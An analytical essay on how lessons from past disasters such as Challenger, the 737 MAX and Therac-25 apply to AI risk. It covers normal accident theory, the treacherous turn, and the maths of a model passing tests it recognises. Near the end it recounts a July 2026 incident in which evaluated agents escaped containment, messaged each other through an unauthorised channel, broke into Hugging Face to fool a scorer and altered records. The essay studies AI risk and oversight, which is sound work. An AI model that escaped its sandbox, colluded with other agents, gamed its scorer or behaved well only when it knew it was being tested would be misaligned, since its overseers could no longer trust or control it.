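A forecast of an AI disaster is a prediction of this kind, but parts of it can be checked now. Staff at AI companies already decide which warnings to act on and which products to release. Nobody can yet observe the later stages, in which a future system causes great harm, so the evidence for a forecast may be good for the early stages and poor for the later ones.

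Even a successful comparison can show that a cause has some effect in the target without showing how large the effect is. Russo (2009) adds in *Comparative process tracing* that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. For example, two companies might both release unsafe products under pressure, one because its managers never hear the warnings and the other because its managers hear them and carry on. A new reporting channel would help only the first company.

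### A tanker's record and an airliner's software

An analogy meant to reassure regulators failed in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, after software called MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down and the pilots could not override it in time. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful performance on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But there were key differences on the 737 MAX, and its pilots did not learn of them.

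Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. While developing the airliner, Boeing gave it more authority over the plane and let it rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. By Steel's standard, the comparison with the tanker's version should therefore have begun with what each version did when a sensor gave a false reading, and whether pilots could recognise the problem and stop it.

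The tanker's flights were evidence about that danger only if some of them had a false reading and the tanker's version would have reacted to it in the same way. Otherwise the tanker would have had the same good record whether or not the airliner was safe, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. The same standard applies to alarming analogies.

### From three disasters to AI companies

The strongest recent argument from past accidents to AI is probably the one by Barkett and colleagues. It is about organisations and relies on the normalisation of deviance, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. This happens when people in an organisation repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster and gradually come to see the practice as normal.

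Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had already found that the O-rings, seals in the booster rockets, had eroded on earlier flights. They documented the erosion openly, but each safe return made it seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Their warning did not stop the launch, because NASA had slipped from requiring proof that a launch was safe to requiring proof that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

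The argument about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Four organisational mechanisms preceded Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes.
2. These mechanisms helped to cause the accidents.
3. The same mechanisms are present in AI companies.
4. AI companies are therefore predisposed to drift toward failure, however capable their systems become.

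The four mechanisms are production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle; false assurance from prior success; structural secrecy, in which hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from the people who need it; and the erosion of independent oversight.

The case histories do not show all four mechanisms before every accident. Barkett and colleagues' account of Challenger is mostly about production pressure and false assurance. Three Mile Island is their example of structural secrecy. Staff had worked around minor faults for years without reporting them, and when a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave contradictory readings and the operators couldn't tell what was happening inside the reactor. The 737 MAX is mainly an example of production pressure and weakened oversight. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus, and its own employees did much of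 the safety analysis that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues write that mechanisms that appeared "singly" in the past appear together in AI companies. That combination might well be more dangerous, but we can't tell from these three accidents.

Within each case, there is fairly good evidence that the mechanisms helped cause the accident. At NASA, for example, the warning was specific and came before the launch, and the demand for proof of danger explains why the warning didn't stop it. But this does not show how much the mechanisms raise the risk of disaster in general, because Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had ended in accidents. They acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure".

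They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of these mechanisms in all five industries it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. This suggests that NASA was not unusual, but it also makes the mechanisms less useful for prediction. Suppose 95 per cent of organisations heading for a disaster have all four, and so do 50 per cent of other organisations doing hazardous work. Finding all four in a company then multiplies the odds that it is heading for a disaster by 1.9. If 90 per cent of the other organisations have them too, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.06. Nobody appears to have measured how common the mechanisms are in organisations that are not heading for a disaster, but the more widespread they are overall, the higher that figure must be.

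A mechanism can cause accidents even if it is too common to help predict them. House fires need oxygen, but an insurer can't use oxygen to judge a particular house's risk because every house contains it. Common causes may still be worth removing, so Barkett and colleagues' recommendations, such as safety teams that do not answer to the managers who want to ship a product, could be sound even if the mechanisms are poor predictors.

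They are too strict in calling it logically invalid to infer safety from the absence of disaster. A clean record can be good evidence against a high risk, as it was for the machine at Tyler. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of such a record would have been only 8 per cent if the risk per flight were 1 in 10, 38 per cent if it were 1 in 25, and 79 per cent if it were 1 in 100. The record was therefore good evidence against a risk of 1 in 10, but it did much less to distinguish 1 in 25 from 1 in 100.

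NASA's more serious mistake was to apply this record, which came from flights in milder weather, to a launch in colder weather than the boosters were designed for. The cold affected the part that the engineers were worried about. A company could make a similar mistake whenever it releases a more capable AI model based on its predecessor's record. Barkett and colleagues recommend that each new generation have its own evidence of safety. This advice carries over well because it depends only on the new model differing from the old one in ways that matter.

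### Are the mechanisms present in AI companies?

Of these mechanisms, the evidence about AI companies is strongest for oversight, since the companies write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing's certification of its own aircraft. But the FAA already had the power to refuse a certificate, and gradually came to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. Barkett and colleagues describe AI governance as embryonic, so there has been little oversight to erode. The lack of a regulator may be just as dangerous, but it makes the 737 MAX a less direct precedent.

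For structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who left AI companies and publicly complained that products took priority. They propose a systematic study of such accounts, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI. Khosrowi recommends this kind of testimony when statistics can't help, and several of the accounts describe standards slipping as successive releases caused no visible trouble. But people who resign over safety are the most likely to have seen such a problem, so researchers would also need to interview colleagues who stayed.

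The evidence for production pressure is more general. Commercial competition is obvious, but Barkett and colleagues make the stronger claim that people who argue for caution now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. They support this mainly with theoretical and policy writing about AI races. Records of particular release decisions, such as a company's internal messages, would be better evidence because they could show who bore the burden of proof.

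In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment by chaining several exploits and compromised another organisation's live systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not that OpenAI had come to regard such failures as normal. Showing that would require evidence of how its staff had treated earlier warning signs and what they did after the incident.

Steel's method suggests focusing on the point where engineers notice an anomaly and decide whether to tolerate it. NASA's engineers could inspect an O-ring, measure the erosion and compare it with what the design allowed. In AI, as Barkett and colleagues admit, it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. They think this makes the danger greater, since people can't correct what they can't see. But it also changes the mechanism, because deviance requires a standard. A company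 without one may take excessive risks out of ignorance, without ever having become less careful.

AI companies also know far more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They employ large safety teams, and researchers have published widely on how organisations fail. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness won't prevent drift while the same structures remain in place, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. It is unclear whether awareness is a critical difference, and the answer probably depends on whether anyone aware of the danger has the authority to stop a release.

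The argument therefore shows that drift in AI companies deserves investigation, which is the more modest of an analogy's two purposes. It does not support an estimate of how likely a failure is or how much harm one would do. The harm depends on what the systems can do and whether anything else would prevent it.

### A test using safety policies

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence also fits a more favourable interpretation. A company that loosens its safety policy may be normalising deviance, or it may have learned that a precaution was unnecessary. They propose comparing successive versions of the policies to tell which is happening. Changes should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but competitive events if it is normalising deviance, in which case the rules should also become more permissive over time.

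It is a good proposal, because it could count against their thesis as well as for it. How informative it would be depends on how often competitive events happen. Suppose that when a drifting company loosens its policy, there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival released a major model in the previous month, while for a learning company the chance is 40 per cent. One loosening that follows a rival's release then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of drift. If eight out of ten do so, and they are independent, the ratio is

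(0.6/0.4)⁸ × (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 11.

Now suppose rivals release major models almost every month, so the chances are 95 and 90 per cent. Even if all ten changes followed a release, the ratio would be only (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7.

There may also be too few revisions to study. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. A rival's release can be both a competitive event and evidence about safety, for example if it shows that a feared ability turned out to be harmless. Barkett and colleagues predict that the thresholds of a company that learns would be "qualified or strengthened", but a qualified threshold could look much like a weakened one. To keep their expectations from biasing the results, researchers should define these categories in advance and have people rate each change without knowing its date.

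A clear result would be evidence that AI companies have these mechanisms, but it would still take separate evidence to show that companies with these mechanisms tend to end in disaster.

### Lessons for existing systems only

Kroll and colleagues draw similar organisational lessons from disasters but want to apply them more narrowly. They reject questions about risk "from AI" or from hypothetical future inventions, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems. They think the safety of AI, like that of any technology, depends as much on the people, incentives and institutions around it as on its components.

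One case is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk staff ran an internal test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, so they changed the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss because rates had risen. The sale set off a run, and the bank collapsed. The test stopped protecting the bank because people altered it after it gave an unwelcome result. An AI company could do the same with its safety evaluations, so the lesson applies even if banks and AI companies have little else in common.

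Kroll and colleagues also give the example of site reliability engineering, a safety practice that many large technology companies already use. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and if a service exceeds this limit, staff can delay new features until it is stable again. This counts against the idea that software changes too quickly for such discipline. But companies lose money when their services are down, so they have their own reasons to follow the rule. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

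Their caution about future systems is partly justified. Nobody can inspect the incentives or safeguards around a system that does not exist, so the most important stages of an analogy to one cannot be checked. This is a reason to be less confident, but not to reject the question. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. Engineers often do this before the system is finished. They could do the same for a more capable AI system, though the results become more speculative the further the system is from anything people have built.

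### Normal accident theory

A theory of accidents could make it easier to compare systems by identifying in advance which features matter. The best known is normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed after Three Mile Island and set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators can't fully see or understand. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one immediately affects the next. Both features were present in the 2003 blackout, when operators didn't notice that their alarms had failed and overloaded lines shut down in a cascade.

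*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that the two features also make conflicting demands on an organisation. Operators need freedom to respond quickly to surprises, which favours decentralised control, but keeping everyone's actions consistent favours central control. In Perrow's view, no organisation can fully have both.

Maas's *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) argues that many uses of AI fit Perrow's normal accident theory, perhaps better than nuclear power or aviation do. Machine-learning systems are often opaque, and in areas such as high-speed trading they act too fast for people to intervene. Extra safeguards may add complexity and encourage operators to trust the system too much. Opacity also makes near misses harder to recognise, so there may be few warnings to learn from. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used Perrow's theory in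 a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, alongside research on organisations that rarely have serious accidents.

Maas allows for exceptions. A program that advises judges on sentencing may be biased, but people act on its advice slowly enough to check it. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and may share what they learn. Neither exception holds on a battlefield, where speed gives an advantage and an enemy may try to deceive the system. The theory therefore applies to particular uses of AI, not to AI in general. The same model could be loosely coupled when it drafts a report for someone to read and tightly coupled when it controls a power grid.

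### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Other researchers replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods without a major accident. These high-reliability organisations put safety first, train constantly, build in redundancy and treat small irregularities as warnings. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how these organisations get around Perrow's dilemma by letting people on the spot make decisions while a strong shared culture keeps their goals aligned.

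The US Navy's submarine safety programme is a good example, though its record is debatable. Leveson counts no losses among the submarines it covered. Kroll and colleagues count one, the USS Scorpion, which sank after the navy had cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return the submarine to service sooner. The programme looks effective on either count, since about 18 losses would have been expected at the earlier rate. But excluding the Scorpion because it missed the required work would hide the failure that matters most here. The record would then be evidence that the work protects submarines, but not that an organisation under pressure will keep doing it.

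Some researchers have tried to reconcile the two theories by looking at how organisations change over time. In their account, a reliable organisation gradually departs from its written procedures because the shortcuts are efficient and nothing goes wrong. Then an emergency requires close coordination that its staff have stopped practising. This is plausible, but it makes the theories harder to test, because if people call an organisation highly reliable only until it has an accident, no accident can count against the idea.

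Normal accident theory has a similar problem. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a system can run for any length of time without such an accident and still have one later. The theory calls these accidents "inevitable", but that might mean once in ten years or once in ten thousand years, and most people deciding whether to build something would care only if it were the shorter interval.

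The sociologist Andrew Hopkins is more critical still. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts poorly, seems wrong in some crucial respects and offers policymakers little help. He adds that attempts to extend it with ideas about power and interest groups have really replaced it. The 2003 blackout supports his point about coverage. Although the grid was complex and tightly coupled, investigators mostly blamed overgrown trees, missing studies and untested repairs. Better management could have corrected all of these without simplifying the grid.

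### Evidence from seventy refineries

Perrow's theory can be tested if it is a claim about accident rates. More complex and tightly coupled sites should then have more accidents over the same period than simpler, more loosely coupled ones. Researchers had done very few such tests by 2001, according to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), which describes a statistical test on these plants and refineries.

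In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 US petroleum refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated the availability of resources as an organisational factor associated with coupling, and found a statistically significant relationship between it and reliability (p = 0.01). If the two were unrelated, a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance in about one in a hundred such studies, but the p-value does not show how large the effect was.

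The word "validated" in the title seems too strong for this result. Resources may provide slack, as the theory requires, but they also pay for maintenance, training and newer equipment. Even without Perrow's theory, we might expect better-funded refineries to be more reliable. The finding is therefore probable whether or not the theory is true, so its likelihood ratio may not be far above 1. A better test would compare refineries with similar budgets but different amounts of slack between their units.

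The small sample also limits what the study can show about catastrophes. Seventy refineries over five years provide 350 refinery-years. If a catastrophe happens once in 1,000 refinery-years, the expected number in the sample is 0.35, and the chance of seeing none is about 70 per cent. The differences in reliability that Wolf measured must therefore have come mostly from more common failures, which may or may not have the same causes as catastrophes.

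Even so, unlike the cases of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, a study like this includes sites where nothing terrible happened and has a known exposure. Because all the sites are refineries, fewer other differences can explain the result. Such a study is most convincing when case studies point to the same cause.

Testing a theory at seventy refineries does not show that it holds for AI companies. The refineries share a technology, an industry and a national system of regulation, any of which could partly explain the result. A closer test would rate several hundred uses of AI for complexity and coupling before anyone knew how they would turn out, and then compare their failure rates per task.

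## How general and goal-directed AI differs from older automation

Refineries, airliners and radiation machines each do one job, and none searches for new ways to reach a goal. A single AI model may now do thousands of jobs, and companies increasingly run such models as agents that pursue a goal over many steps. People who reject older accidents as evidence about AI usually cite one of these two differences, or argue that a bad enough AI accident would leave nobody to learn from it. Each difference undermines only some of the inferences from past accidents.

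### One model with many uses

Generality is the ability of one system to do many kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not specify. It mainly makes test results less informative. AECL could have checked the Therac-25 against a short list of requirements, such as the turntable position matching the beam. A general model has no complete list of requirements, and people use it in ways its developers never tested. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns.

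Some safety engineers think this rules out AI for the most dangerous uses. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) calls AI an "unassurable" technology and says nuclear command systems should not use it.

The difference is one of degree, though. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents came from flawed requirements, so older specifications were incomplete too. A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee good tests either. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from Epic whose only task was to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis first.

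The lack of a specification therefore makes the risk estimate more uncertain. Good test results justify less confidence about untested uses, but that is no reason to think those uses are dangerous.

Generality also means that many organisations may depend on one model, so their systems may fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different program, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. We would expect ten failures a year, and almost every year would have at least one. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing everywhere at once. We would still expect an average of ten failures a year, but 99 years in 100 would have none, and in the other year every hospital would have one.

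A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when everyone uses the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run an AI program, and none of the programs fails in a year. If the programs are independent, that result is about 8,500 times as likely with a yearly failure rate of 0.1 per cent as with a rate of 1 per cent. If they are copies of one model that fails everywhere or nowhere, it is only about 1.01 times as likely. Real cases lie somewhere in between, because hospitals would use the model differently. Older automation had the same problem on a smaller scale, since many Airbus planes carried the type of speed probe that iced up on Air France 447.

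Sharing a model also speeds up repairs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, whereas Air France's mechanics had to change probes plane by plane. But a faulty update spreads just as fast, and nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded. Sharing a model doesn't clearly raise or lower the average risk, but it makes very large failures more likely.

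### Systems that work around obstacles

Agency means choosing actions over many steps to reach a goal, and adapting to obstacles along the way. It makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, because an AI system with a goal might behave differently during a test. The Therac-25's fault involved no goal. It occurred when someone edited the prescription fast enough, whether or not a patient was on the table, so Hager could reproduce it.

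The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn. An AI with harmful goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and acts on those goals once nobody can stop it. Until then, its record looks like that of a harmless system.

The effect on the evidence can be calculated. Suppose a system does harm in a share p of the situations where it could, but recognises a share d of its tests and always behaves well in those. The probability that it passes n tests is

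[1 − (1 − d)p]ⁿ.

Suppose a harmful system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing any test it does not recognise as a test, and passes every test it does recognise. If it never recognises a test, it has a 0.7 per cent chance of passing all 500 tests, so a perfect record is about 150 times as likely from a harmless system as from a harmful one. If it recognises 99 per cent of its tests, it has a 95 per cent chance of passing them all, and a perfect record is only 1.05 times as likely from a harmless system. Evidence as strong as in the first case would then require a perfect record over about 50,000 tests.

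This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety, but not evidence of danger. Someone who accepts the argument should return to roughly the estimate of risk they held before the tests, so their estimate should rise only if the tests had lowered it.

Agency also weakens the case for layered safeguards. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, a random fault gets past both once in a million. But an agent that is blocked can try something else, and its chance of getting through grows with each new approach. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 50,000 varied attempts will almost certainly produce a success. The Therac-20 bug repeatedly blew fuses in Chicago but harmed nobody, because the interlocks stopped it and a bug can't change its approach. Agency therefore raises the risk, at least for agents with a reason to get past a safeguard.

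Unlike the Therac-25, an agent can also recognise that an action would cause harm and stop. The added risk from agency therefore depends on the agent's goals and which limits it respects.

### Accidents that leave no second attempt

Engineers can learn from an accident only if someone survives to investigate it and build a safer version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would not get this chance with artificial superintelligence. According to *IABIED Book Review*, their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", examines what makes engineering problems hard and draws lessons from hard problems of the past, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 10*.

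Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses historical failures to argue that some projects allow no correction after a mistake. Controllers lost the Mars lander Viking 1 when they lost their only means of sending it corrections. Another spacecraft, Mars Observer, failed after vapour built up for 11 months without any sensor detecting it. The post also discusses the Chernobyl reactor and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940.

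These cases show that capable people can fail when they have no chance to correct a mistake. They don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky picked them for their outcome. Viking 1 had landed successfully and worked for six years before the mistake. One reader of the post notes that Germany's plan to get past the Maginot Line was also a single attempt, and it worked. Another reader says that at least two people had calculated in classified reports how the Chernobyl reactor could explode, but officials considered the remedy too expensive. If so, Chernobyl was partly an ordinary case of ignored warnings.

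Only the spacecraft were lost in these accidents, and their engineers also survived to build others. Past disasters provide no evidence about what a superintelligence could do, so they can't show whether one could cause an accident that "kills the observer", in the words of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

Other researchers reply that people can learn from smaller failures first. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a great deal about alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, and Joe Carlsmith points out that people still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied any of this, and that what matters is whether people will learn enough.

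A hypothetical example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a superintelligence could have twenty flaws, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of proving fatal. If nobody removes any of them, disaster is almost certain. If eighteen also appear in weaker systems and engineers correct all eighteen, the chance of disaster falls to 51 per cent. Trial and error would have greatly reduced the risk, but building the system would still be a terrible idea. The two sides disagree about how many flaws appear only in the most capable systems, and accidents with older machines can't show how many do.

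Engineers made engines safe through accidents because they could try again after each one. Optimists infer that engineers will make AI safe the same way, but this inference fails only for failures large enough to prevent another attempt. Being unable to recover doesn't make a first failure more likely. It does raise the expected harm, because one such failure would do so much damage.

### Differences that point to lower risk

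Some differences make AI failures easier to investigate. The investigators of Air France 447 could not repeat the flight with the same crew, but a developer can copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. This allows controlled comparisons like the one between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, but with far fewer other differences.

Developers can also run far more tests before release. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The hospital in Tyler treated 500 patients safely, which gives a limit of about 1 in 170, while a million tests without a failure would give 3 in a million. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is less likely for a general system, and that the system does not recognise the tests, which is less certain for a goal-directed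 one.

People can also inspect the system. Narayanan and Kapoor say this helps anyone trying to detect deception, but that its value depends on investment in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other programs can read it.

Finally, with AI, researchers described the hazard before any disaster occurred. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 apparently left out software errors, whereas AI developers already test powerful models for deception. Testing lowers the risk only as far as companies act on what they find.

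### The case for AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can handle AI accidents much as they handled earlier ones, though they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They are optimistic because other steps have to happen before a capability leads to a disaster.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that risks arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, and that deployment is slow where mistakes could do serious harm. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. It also argues that organisations extend trust gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it make important decisions.

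They expect developers and the organisations that use AI to prevent most accidents, because unsafe products lose money, and they want regulators to act where markets fail. Competition made steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants less safe for a time, until regulation made companies bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the market, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was set to close.

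Narayanan and Kapoor also think the methods already exist. Engineers can make systems stop automatically when they cross a safety threshold, limit each program to the access it needs, and make actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as "speculative". They mean that research might show the true risk to be zero, not that it is zero.

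They acknowledge exceptions. They leave out military AI and accept that one company could become so large that its failure would be catastrophic. They also give social media as a counterexample, since its harms are hard to trace, competition has made matters worse, and regulators have been slow.

The argument about gradual deployment is the strongest part, since it explains why an organisation would notice many faults while they still did little harm. The historical part is weaker, because a comparison of four car companies can't separate the effect of caution from those of money and engineering skill, and a list of industries that regulators made safer is open to the same objection as a list of conquests. The argument also assumes that people decide what an AI system has access to. This assumption is weaker for an agentic system, which could skip the gradual steps by obtaining access nobody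 gave it.

### When a difference becomes an excuse

In 2026 a critic of arguments for extreme AI risk objected that "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any precedent. A defender can say that superintelligence has no comparable past cases, that enough intelligence would overcome any bottleneck, or that the future system will differ in whatever way would support the argument. No observation could then count against the claim. The critic thinks this is why people who know the same facts give probabilities as far apart as 1 and 50 per cent. He adds that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so deductions about an unprecedented system deserve even less trust.

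One reply is that history can't answer every question. The fact that electricity and television did not automate all intellectual work is poor evidence that AI won't, because it is much clearer how AI could. The person who made this reply accepted that conceptual arguments often go wrong but saw no better way to estimate the chance that AI will disempower humanity.

The critic is right that a bare assertion such as "a superintelligence would find a way" does not show which evidence is weaker, or why. A specific mechanism can show this. For example, if a model can recognise tests, passing them is weaker evidence of safety, but the evidence about how companies handle complaints is unaffected. The point about slavery applies to both sides, because if prediction is that hard, nobody should be confident that the risk is tiny either.

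People who claim that AI is normal can become just as unresponsive to evidence, for example by attributing every AI incident to poor security, however capable the system was.

A claimed difference between AI and older automation is testable if it makes some observation more likely and its supporters name that observation in advance. To test whether agency makes good behaviour misleading, researchers could give a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare how often it breaks the rules. A gap would support the claim. The absence of a gap would be weaker evidence against it, because the model might detect that both versions are tests. To test claims about generality, researchers could check whether failures in unrelated uses rise together after a model is updated.

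Nobody can safely test the final step of the argument about recoverability, but researchers can check whether corrections that worked on one generation of models still work on the next. If those corrections repeatedly stopped working, Yudkowsky's position would become more plausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions can be tested, which is a strength. But they are about how capable AI will become, and a system could cause serious accidents without being good at either task.

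### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a test of how well they could exploit software weaknesses. Their environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but between 11 and 13 July they carried out a large-scale intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had directed them to do this, and they obtained limited private data. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered it the first real case of a loss of control over AI.

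Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

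Early reports said the agents were trying to cheat on the test and had obtained information that raised their scores. Later investigations found that the agents could already produce the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's own scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past, so the intrusion did not help them.

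The incident helps most with the difference in agency, because it shows that an AI agent can work around a safeguard without our having to extrapolate from accidents with older technology, such as a radiation machine. OpenAI's security team blocked some of the agents' activity at the beginning of July, and within days the agents had found other ways to communicate and reach the internet. They were also persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198.

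However, it did not look like a treacherous turn, because the agents misbehaved during a test, while people could still stop them, and investigators could read much of their reasoning. The agents did act deceptively, altering records to mislead the scorer. OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to their behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Some agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

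Generality played a smaller part. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks, and they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. The involvement of 700 agents shows how one model's tendencies can produce many failures at once, but they are not 700 independent observations because they influenced one another.

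Everyone survived the incident, and OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its safeguards. This fits Christiano's expectation that people will learn from smaller failures. But it doesn't show whether the lessons will hold for much more capable systems, so it doesn't narrow the difference in recoverability between those systems and older automation.

In other respects the incident closely resembles older accidents. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. A team at OpenAI had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. In 2003 FirstEnergy's computer staff similarly restarted a server and assumed they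 had solved the problem. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It connected its agents to the attack three days later.

Many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented incidents like this, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI's tests give this view some support. The company had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products, and when it later added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this estimate may be too favourable because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. It blames both inadequate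 security and models that advanced faster than it expected.

The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore mixed. Ordinary safeguards apparently would have helped a lot. But the harm arose while a company was developing and testing AI, whereas they expect risks to come mainly from deployment. They also expected agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. These agents gained nothing from their intrusion, but they were effective enough to break into another company.

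In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases, the earliest from the previous October, in which models hid mistakes, looked for login details they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to the public internet. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, including 25 in which agents both exceeded their task and acted deceptively. Neither source gives a rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tasks agents completed properly. OpenAI's disclosures were also voluntary. Booth notes that the laws in California and New York require companies to report only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, which could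 eventually supply the missing figures.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models. The incident is good evidence that agents can cross boundaries people set for them. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so it is much weaker evidence that crossing those boundaries will lead to a catastrophe.

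The July incident may still outweigh all the older cases on some questions, such as whether capable agents with a hard task and weak supervision will often break rules to complete it. To use invented figures, an incident like this by mid-2026 might have had a probability of 50 per cent if the answer is yes and 5 per cent if it is no, a likelihood ratio of 10. The Therac-25 deaths were about equally likely either way, so their ratio is close to 1, and adding more cases like them would change almost nothing. The July incident also needs less of a discount for selection, because it came from a few companies over a few years rather than from all of history.

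The older accidents remain more relevant to the claim that companies dismiss early warnings, because that claim doesn't depend on whether the machine has a goal. The July incident is another example of this, along with AECL and FirstEnergy.

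## Base rates and the choice of comparison class

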